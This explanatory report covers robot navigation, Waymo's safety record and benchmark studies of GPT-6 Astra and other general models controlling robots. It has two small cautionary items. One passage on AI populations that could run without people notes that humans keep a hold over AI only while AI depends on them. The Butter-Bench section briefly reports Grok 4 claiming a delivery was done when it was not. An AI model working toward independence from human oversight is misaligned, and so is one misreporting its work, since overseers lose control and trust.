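Research benchmarks test the skills in isolation. Google DeepMind (2018) trained a software agent to find its way around several cities from Google Street View photographs, with no traffic and no vehicle to control. *UrbanVerse* (2025) trained software in simulated streets and tested it on real ones without further training. It used a wheeled delivery robot and a four-legged robot in 16 places, which included sidewalks blocked by parked cars, narrow gates, ramps, street crossings and obstacles that appeared just after a sharp turn. These tests cover many of the difficulties a robot would face in an open city, but each is a short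 route that the robot starts already charged and in position.

*Towards Autonomous Micromobility through Scalable Urban Simulation* includes a longer task, in which a four-legged robot crosses about a kilometer of simulated city, and compares three ways of controlling the robot. With the AI left in control, the robot needed the least human intervention but had the worst safety results and completed the least of the route. Counting interventions alone can therefore be a misleading measure of autonomy, since a low count can also mean that nobody noticed the robot was lost.

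VICE's *This Robot Just Broke a Guinness World Record by Walking 66 Miles* describes the longest walk, in which AgiBot's A2 humanoid went from Suzhou to Shanghai in three days along highways and busy city streets. The company says the robot obeyed traffic rules throughout. It averaged about 22 miles a day, far beyond the range of the laboratory tests. But the walk was a distance record, not a benchmark, and a robot can set such a record with a support crew alongside.

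### Waymo's cars

Waymo's driverless taxis have by far the most experience of any robots in open cities. They have no hands and can't climb a curb, but they deal with traffic, strangers and weather all day. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports that they give more than half a million rides a week. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo found that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

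Waymo did the analysis, and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable. Still, with so many miles and such a large gap, the result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence on deaths is weaker because American drivers average only a little over one death per 100 million miles. At that rate, 270 million miles would include three or four deaths.

The crash figures don't show how well Waymo's cars interpret unusual situations. On November 11, 2026, California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, so the episode would not appear in the injury statistics. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but kept its cars running on city streets. By the end of the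 month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

Zador and colleagues described this weakness in 2022. They argued that a self-driving car doesn't know a crate falling off a truck is dangerous unless its training included one, and that it may treat an empty plastic bag as something it must never hit. Waymo's safety record suggests that they underestimated how much training could achieve, but the freeway closure is the kind of case they had in mind. Most people who saw patrol cars blocking a road would understand that they were meant to stop, even if they had never seen a road closed that way.

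Waymo's cars wouldn't pass the demanding version of the city test, because people charge, clean and repair them at depots, and remote staff can advise them in unclear situations. Progress has also been slow. Brooks, the roboticist who built the can-collecting Herbert, first attended a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich in 1987, and first rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012. Brooks says Waymo's San Francisco license covers about 4,000 vehicles, a tiny share of the cars in the city.

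### A population that needs no people

A robot that passed even the demanding version would still depend on the city's people, who generate its electricity, make its spare parts and keep the roads open. In the most extreme version of the idea, AI systems and robots could do without people altogether. If every human suddenly died, they could run the power plants, mines, chip factories and robot factories well enough to keep making copies of themselves indefinitely. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has proposed something similar as a working definition of AGI.

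A population of robots could survive even if it constantly lost individual robots, as long as it built new ones fast enough. Pigeon populations persist in a similar way, although individual pigeons often die young. A million robots that each lasted five years would need about 550 replacements a day.

A robot that works 20 hours a day for five years works about 36,500 hours in its lifetime. If the population can spend half its working hours replacing itself, each new robot can take at most 18,250 hours of work to build, including a share of the mining, chip-making and power supply, and of the upkeep of all the factories involved. If it takes more than that, the population shrinks until it collapses, which is the can-collecting robot's irrecoverable deficit on a much larger scale.

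Neither achievement implies the other. A robot could get by very well in San Francisco without being able to make a chip. A self-sufficient population might consist entirely of specialized machines that work in factories designed around them and could not cross a busy street. Without people, the machines would have no strangers, thieves or sidewalk laws to deal with, and they could rebuild the city to suit themselves. Unlike living things, an AI can copy itself to another computer in moments, but making the computers is the hard part of reproducing.

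Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate whose participants include Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress. It identifies robot hands as one of two things still missing. The human hand has many touch sensors and can move very precisely, and robots can dance more easily than they can pick something up without crushing it. That fits the evidence from flat-pack furniture and computer cables. Gajewski forecasts that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble others like itself. Even if that is right, the parts would still come from factories that people run.

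Nobody could test this directly, and waiting to see it happen might not help, because people might go on running power plants long after AI systems could do it. For the same reason, Nilsson's employment test had to be based on the jobs machines could do rather than the jobs they were doing. Researchers would have to estimate the capability one industry at a time, by checking how long a mine, a chip plant or a power station could run with nobody inside. A wrong estimate could be serious, since people have some hold over AI systems as long as those systems need people to keep them running.

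## General-purpose models put in control of robots

Most of the robots in earlier sections ran on models trained on recordings of robots. Researchers have also put general-purpose models in direct control of robots, and since September 2026 many of these experiments have used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI did not design Astra for the physical world, but Hindustan Times reports that it could teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge once connected to a robotic arm.

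These experiments help show whether intelligence acquired mostly from text and images carries over to controlling a robot. Tan and Jaiswal's necessity argument suggests it should carry over badly, because language leaves so much out. Moravec's paradox predicts good reasoning and clumsy movement. The experiments are an imperfect test of both ideas, since outsiders can't easily check how many robot videos Astra's training included. FlowEval's novelty score can't be used to check this, because it works only on models that use flow matching.

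### A robot that passes the butter

A year earlier, general-purpose models did badly even at robot tasks that needed no hands. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) gave six models control of a small wheeled robot with a camera, a map and a tray but no arms. The models chose from simple commands, such as driving a set distance, taking a photo, going to a point on the map or messaging someone. Each model tried each of six tasks five times.

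For a human baseline, three people used a web page to steer the same robot with the same commands. They did not know the tasks or the layout of the building beforehand.

| Task | Best score by any model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find packages near the exit | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package contains butter | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the customer has moved, and look or ask | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the customer has taken the butter | 20% | 67% |
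| Plan a long route as a series of short ones | 60% | 100% |
| Do the whole delivery | 40% | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average of the models, 40 percent, compared with 95 percent for people. Many of the failures were lapses of common sense. Grok 4 reported that the butter had arrived and set off for its charger six seconds later. During development, one model drove the robot down stairs until the researchers told it that it had wheels. Even Claude Opus 4.1's 60 percent on route planning was probably luck, because the models kept choosing points in a straight line through walls and the robot sometimes drifted around the corner.

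Google's Gemini ER 1.5, a version trained for reasoning about robots, succeeded in 8 of 30 attempts (27 percent), against 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The difference could easily be due to chance.

### Astra chooses every movement

In September 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, tested whether Astra could control a robot's arms without a trained robot model in between. They used RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tabletop tasks for a two-armed robot. Each attempt went as follows:

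1. Astra received the instruction, a short description of the task and its scoring, images from three cameras, and the position of both grippers.
2. It named a target, such as a new position and angle for the left gripper.
3. Ordinary software worked out the joint movements and carried them out.
4. Astra received new images and a report of how far the gripper had ended up from its target, then named the next one.

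The cycle could repeat up to 100 times. Astra succeeded in 22.5 percent of 2,100 attempts, compared with 19.3 percent for the best of the 40 robot models on the public leaderboard. The robot models did not get the written task descriptions, so the comparison may favor Astra a little. GPT-5.5 succeeded only 0.9 percent of the time with the same set-up, so the set-up alone can't explain Astra's result.

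Astra's success rate varied widely from task to task, which its average does not show. Astra stacked blocks according to a written instruction 40 percent of the time, while none of the 40 robot models managed more than 3 percent. It never succeeded at inserting tubes, which the best of the 40 did 59 percent of the time. In one attempt at another task, Astra knocked over a half-built tower while reaching for the next block.

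Zhang and colleagues then interfered with the robot in eight scenes that Astra had already solved. With the camera images upside down, Astra succeeded in all eight. When they reversed the direction of the coordinates, so that a command to move forward moved the arm back, it succeeded in four. In one of these, it wrote a note that its estimate of forward and back had been reversed. Eight scenes are too few for precise figures, but they suggest that Astra can correct itself during a task.

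They also tried Astra on real robots, but stopped after it repeatedly issued unsafe commands and damaged equipment. Nobody was hurt.

### Twelve benchmarks with notes and extra time

In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (October 2026), Cai, Wu and colleagues tested Astra in 12 simulated settings to find the most it could do. They changed two of the usual rules in ways that favored the model.

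The first change was to let Astra prepare by studying each benchmark's demonstrations, which developers normally use to train robot models. There were typically 10 demonstrations per task in RoboDojo and 100 in the two benchmarks for many-fingered hands. Astra then wrote itself notes containing strategies, example movements, reference pictures, short programs and advice on recovering from mistakes. The researchers froze the notes before testing and started every attempt in a fresh session. Astra's weights never changed, so this was in-context learning rather than fine-tuning.

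The second change let the robot take up to ten times as many steps as the official limit. An unfinished attempt continued without a reset.

The table compares the results with the best published scores as of October 12. All figures are success rates in percent.

| Benchmark | What the robot does | Best earlier score | Astra, official limit | Astra, up to ten times the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
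| LIBERO-Long++ | Chains of tabletop jobs | 82.0 | 97.5 | 100.0 |
| LIBERO-PRO | Tabletop jobs with altered scenes | 92.6 | 98.3 | 99.3 |
| LIBERO-Ultra-Long | Very long chains of tabletop jobs | 44.0 | 82.2 | 98.9 |
| RoboDojo | Varied two-armed tabletop jobs | 31.4 | 27.6 | 81.9 |
| RoboLab | Tabletop jobs, no demonstrations | 42.9 | 57.1 | 69.2 |
| SIMPLE | Walking and handling by a humanoid | 92.5 | 96.3 | 98.8 |
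| BEHAVIOR | Household activities | 14.8 | 37.0 | Not tested |
| DexJoCo | Tool use with many-fingered hands | 40.3 | 78.2 | 87.3 |
| Bench2Dex | Two-handed jobs with many-fingered hands | 25.5 | 25.6 | 61.5 |
| VLN-CE RxR | Following directions through a building | 76.5 | 82.0 | 90.0 |
| VLN-CE R2R | Following directions through a building | 81.3 | 80.0 | 88.0 |
| LHPR-VLN | Reaching several places in order | 5.3 | 21.1 | 28.9 |

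The RoboDojo figures are for Astra without a trained robot model. Systems that used Astra also held two of the earlier records, on LIBERO-PRO and VLN-CE R2R.

Some of these comparisons are rough. DexJoCo involved only 55 attempts, so the true success rate with extra steps could plausibly be between about 76 and 94 percent. In LHPR-VLN, the researchers kept only the 114 routes, out of 205, on which every target was visible along the way, which probably made the test easier than the one that produced the earlier scores.

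The BEHAVIOR result comes from 100 attempts, one at each household activity in the 2026 challenge, so the true rate could be from about 28 to 47 percent. The challenge's November winner has since scored 48.2 percent, more than Astra, though Astra came fairly close with its weights unchanged.

Astra completed 1 percent of the activities when it had to specify the angle of every joint in the robot's arms, and 37 percent when it specified where each hand should go and left the angles to ordinary software. The lower score was therefore a poor measure of how well Astra understood housework.

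### Why extra steps help

Astra often fails at first, detects the failure from camera images, and tries something else. While folding a pair of glasses in a DexJoCo task, it switched to approaching them from the side, tested its grip with a small lift, and finished after the official limit. On RoboDojo, about three quarters of the attempts that had not succeeded within the limit succeeded with extra steps. The success rate rose most on precise tasks, from 15 to 87.5 percent.

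Extra steps can also make up for missing notes. On a matched set of 80 attempts in SIMPLE, Astra succeeded 81 percent of the time without notes and 96 percent with them. With ten times the steps, it succeeded 99 percent of the time with or without notes.

Extra steps help much less when a mistake is final. In LHPR-VLN, the robot announces when it has reached each place and can't take back a wrong announcement. Astra reached individual places 63 percent of the time. If success at each place were independent, it would complete about 40 percent of routes with two places, 25 percent with three and 16 percent with four. It actually completed 29 percent of routes, which is about what compounding errors would produce.

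The step limit also restricts how long the robot moves, but not how long the model computes. RoboDojo's official limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of motion, and Astra computed for an average of 55 minutes per attempt under them. With the extended limit, each attempt took an average of more than three and a half hours and about 39 million tokens, the small pieces of text and images that a model processes. Cai and colleagues estimate the cost at roughly a dollar per million tokens, or about $39 per attempt at a tabletop job.

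### A slow model with a fast controller

Pairing Astra with a trained robot model can reduce this delay, because the trained model reacts far faster, though it is worse at unfamiliar instructions. Cai and colleagues tried several pairings on RoboDojo, using a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on the benchmark. All the pairings kept to the official step limits.

| Set-up | Success rate | Astra's tokens (millions) |
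|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% | None |
| Astra sets subgoals, π0.5 carries them out unchecked | 5.8% | 0.4 |
| Astra alone, one movement at a time | 15.6% | 2.6 |
| Astra checks each movement that π0.5 proposes | 23.6% | 7.7 |
| Astra checks four proposed movements at a time | 25.8% | 2.8 |
| Astra alone, with notes from demonstrations | 29.7% | 9.6 |
| Astra with notes, checking two proposed movements at a time | 54.2% | 19.3 |

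Giving the robot model π0.5 a list of subgoals achieved nothing, which suggests that its weakness was carrying out the steps rather than choosing them. Performance improved only when Astra could accept, change or reject each proposed movement. If the token counts are averages per attempt, as they appear to be, the best set-up cost about $36 per success, and checking four movements at a time cost about $11.

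Pairing can also save tokens. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) compared the two approaches on 50 RoboDojo scenes each. Astra used 1.13 billion tokens when it controlled the robot directly and 625 million, or about 12.5 million per scene, when it worked with π0.5. The pair succeeded 48 percent of the time. The difference probably comes from how often Astra has to intervene. In this study, Astra corrected the target and moved the gripper into position for π0.5 to take over, whereas checking every proposed movement requires a separate call to Astra.

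### One benchmark, five scores

Astra's scores on RoboDojo vary mostly because the researchers gave it different amounts of help. The table compares five scores, which range from 15.6 to 81.9 percent.

| Tested by | Notes from demonstrations | Trained robot model | Step limit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | No | No | Official | 15.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | No | No | Official | 22.5% |
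| Cai and colleagues | Yes | No | Official | 27.6% |
| Cai and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Official | 54.2% |
| Cai and colleagues | Yes | No | Up to ten times | 81.9% |

The two scores without notes probably differ because Zhang and colleagues gave Astra a description of each task and general operating advice, and because one command could move an arm a long way.

The two teams also seem to disagree about whether demonstrations help. Zhang and colleagues found that showing Astra one demonstration lowered its success rate from 22.9 percent to 17.9 percent with images and to 12.9 percent with a text description. The objects were in other places in that demonstration, so Astra may have copied positions that no longer applied. Cai and colleagues let Astra study ten recordings at length and write down what they had in common. The results are compatible if Astra benefits from extracting a method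 but is misled by a single example.

The notes mostly help with the tasks they came from. Eight RoboDojo tasks have no demonstrations of their own, so Astra had to use notes from the other 34. It succeeded 67.5 percent of the time on these eight, its worst result for any group, even with extra steps. By Chollet's standard, that figure is a better measure of generality than the overall 81.9 percent.

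### Eight real robots

Cai and colleagues also connected Astra to eight real robots, including single arms, a two-armed robot, robots with many-fingered hands, wheeled robots and a Unitree G1 humanoid. Astra was given no demonstrations. People usually wrote a description of the robot for it, but for one wheeled robot Astra wrote the description itself, using the manufacturer's documents and its own checks of the sensors and controllers. An operator stood by with an emergency stop. Most attempts had a 60-minute limit instead of a step limit.

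One model, Astra, could operate all eight robots, and its success depended mainly on the task. It picked up and put down rigid objects in 17 of 18 attempts, folded cloth on one arm in 2 of 4 attempts, and completed 9 of 23 navigation and search tasks on a wheeled robot. It failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug, across three robots. In simulation, with notes and extra steps, it had plugged in a charger in all five attempts.

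Retrying works poorly on real robots. A hard contact can trigger a protective stop that ends the attempt, and a dropped object may be out of reach. Motors also overheat. One robot's two attempts to collect flowers both ended when its torso overheated, and a mechanical hand reached 62°C after its fingers stalled during repeated grasps. Retries also take up people's time, because someone has to supervise the robot. The humanoid spent about 90 percent of each run waiting for Astra to think, and a single handling attempt took more than an hour.

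Human preparation also mattered. With the many-fingered hands, Astra succeeded in all three attempts when a person had written the grasps beforehand, but never picked anything up in three attempts without them.

Astra's most impressive behavior was moving a robot's arm to get a better view. A single-armed robot failed to put a flower in a vase because its grip on the stem hid the mouth of the vase from its camera. On a two-armed robot, Astra moved the free arm until that arm's camera could see the opening, then inserted the flower. Cai and colleagues point out that human operators rarely do this, since they usually watch from where they are standing. Astra therefore probably didn't copy it from demonstrations.

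### What still goes wrong

Astra often can't tell whether a job is physically complete. In one RoboDojo task, it concluded that a mug was hanging on a peg because the handle overlapped the peg in the camera image, but the mug ended up on the table. In a jigsaw task, it could tell that the attempt had not ended but couldn't identify the remaining gap, and its adjustments pulled the pieces apart.

Some of Astra's mistakes can't be undone. It knocked over a cup it was meant to fill, set it upright and went on pouring, but liquid had already spilled on the table. Astra also spoils work it has already done. After storing a laptop and hanging up a pair of headphones, it went back to straighten one earcup and pulled the headphones off their stand.

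The researchers built a simulated apartment to test what happens when time keeps passing while Astra thinks. The robot got only a request, such as to make breakfast, with no demonstrations. In one run, Astra correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set, but the burner stayed on for about 90 seconds after that point, and the egg charred. In another, it left the refrigerator open for nearly eight minutes while it carried fruit to a table.

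The apartment results include only a few examples and no success rate, but the examples still show a problem with existing scores. A benchmark that checks only a few conditions at the end can't detect most of the failures that make a kitchen helper useless. In BEHAVIOR's bacon-cooking activity, for example, bacon counts as cooked once it has been hot enough, even if it has since burned.

### Embodied First Exam

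Cai and colleagues tested Astra with a lot of help, and *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much its performance drops as that help is removed. Wang, Wang and colleagues collected 1,156 simulated tasks for 47 kinds of robot and removed all demonstrations. AI agents could control the robot directly, write a program to control it, or train a new robot model. Most results come from a core set of 456 harder tasks, with one attempt at each.

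In the standard version, an agent gets only the robot's sensor data and usually can't reset the scene, but the simulation pauses while the agent thinks. Astra solved 34 percent of these tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 25 percent and Gemini 4 Argon solved 24 percent. In the privileged version, an agent can read the exact position of everything and restart any number of times. On the 391 tasks that had both versions, Astra solved 77 percent under the privileged rules and 30 percent under the standard rules.

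The researchers then gave Astra the exact positions and unlimited resets it had lacked, separately and together. Its success rate on those 391 tasks rose from 28 percent in the new baseline run to 45 percent with exact positions, 53 percent with unlimited resets and 68 percent with both.

Knowing exact positions made almost no difference in jobs that need precision, such as fitting parts together. Of the precise steps Astra had failed, it solved 21 percent when given exact positions and 19 percent when it tried again without them. With resets, it solved 36 percent. The main problem in these jobs therefore seems to be controlling contact rather than seeing where things are, and Astra can partly overcome it by practicing.

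Astra solved 23 of 54 timing-dependent tasks with the simulation paused, but only 17 in real time. Agents almost always wrote programs for the real-time tasks, since a program can react while the model is still processing. In a soccer match between humanoids, the only agents to win under standard or real-time rules had trained a new robot model. Astra won 10–8 with a newly trained model and lost 3–13 when it had to write the walking movements by hand.

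The 456 tasks leave out most of those that a smaller OpenAI model had already solved, so 34 percent understates how Astra would do on an ordinary mixture of tasks. Astra's score also varied with the software it ran in, from 34 percent of the standard tasks in OpenAI's Codex to 22 percent in Anthropic's Claude Code.

### The Embodied Agent Arena

*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates planning from movement. Its Embodied Agent Arena has 1,000 cases from 32 existing sources and a new geometry test. Some cases ask a question about a picture, such as how far apart two objects are or where to hold a tool. Others require the model to plan using ready-made actions or to control a simulated arm.

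| Model | Spatial questions | Planning (157 tasks) | Manipulation (182 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.4% | 80.3% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 71.6% | 70.1% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.5% | 48.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen-Max | 68.9% | 36.9% | 9.3% |

A model's skill at answering questions about pictures was a poor predictor of how well it controlled a robot. Qwen-Max nearly matched Astra on spatial questions but completed less than a quarter as many manipulation tasks. Models also stopped too soon, or moved an object correctly but to the wrong part of a fixture, such as the outside of a sink instead of its basin.

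Astra leads in the exam by Wang and colleagues but comes third at manipulation in the test by Huang and colleagues. The difference between 41.8 and 47.8 percent is 11 of 182 tasks, each attempted once, so it could be chance. The two studies also ran the models differently. Huang and colleagues connected every model to the robot through a minimal program and gave some models different time and observation limits. Wang and colleagues ran each model in its own company's software or another developer's.

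Neither leaderboard includes people. Butter-Bench is therefore the only one of these tests that directly compares a model with a human controlling the same robot, and the models it tested are more than a year old.

### Two readings of Moravec's paradox

On one reading, the paradox still holds. Astra stacked blocks from a written instruction better than the leading robot models did, but without notes it never got the tubes into their rack. In the Embodied Agent Arena it planned well but succeeded about half as often when it had to move things. It is also extremely slow, as the Stanford Cart was, and can take more than an hour on a handling task that a child could do in seconds.

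The results can also be read as evidence that movement was less special than Moravec thought. Within one generation of OpenAI's models, success on RoboDojo rose from under 1 percent to 22.5 percent, with no training on the benchmark. Astra's success rate on precise jobs rose from 15 to 87.5 percent when it had more steps, so it often had the ability but needed many tries. On BEHAVIOR, the difference between scores of 1 and 37 percent came from the form of the commands. Part of what had looked like a lack of physical skill was the difficulty of calculating joint angles inside a language model.

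The RoboDojo scores also make it hard to generalize about which tasks are difficult for machines. Without notes or extra steps, Astra is much worse than the best robot models at inserting tubes but much better at stacking blocks from a written instruction. This fits Erdil's weaker version of the paradox, that difficulty for people is a poor guide to difficulty for machines, but not the stronger claim that it may be impossible to give machines a one-year-old's skills.

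Some of the remaining gap may be due to the robots. A human-teleoperator baseline for the plug task would be inexpensive and would show how much Astra contributed to the 11 failures.

### Two readings of the necessity argument

These results count against the claim that general intelligence needs a body. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, Astra learned without a body, yet it picked up rigid objects on unfamiliar real robots 17 times out of 18. It also identified a spare arm as a way to look into a vase. If physical understanding required a lifetime of acting in the world, a model with no such experience should not have been able to do either.

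A supporter of the argument can reply that Astra relied on human experience. People with bodies wrote the text, took the pictures and steered the robots in the demonstrations, and a person wrote the grasps that made the many-fingered hands work. Astra also failed where experience is hard to put into words, such as judging how a plug feels as it meets the socket. On this reading, 37 percent of household activities is roughly the limit of what second-hand knowledge can achieve.

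The reply supports only a narrower claim, that some skills with force and contact have to come from somebody's physical experience. It doesn't show that the experience must be the learner's own, which was already the weak point of the banana example. Astra's improvement with extra steps is the best evidence that acting matters, but its weights stay fixed during a task. It seems to find out by acting where this mug is and how this drawer opens, but it already had general knowledge of mugs and drawers.
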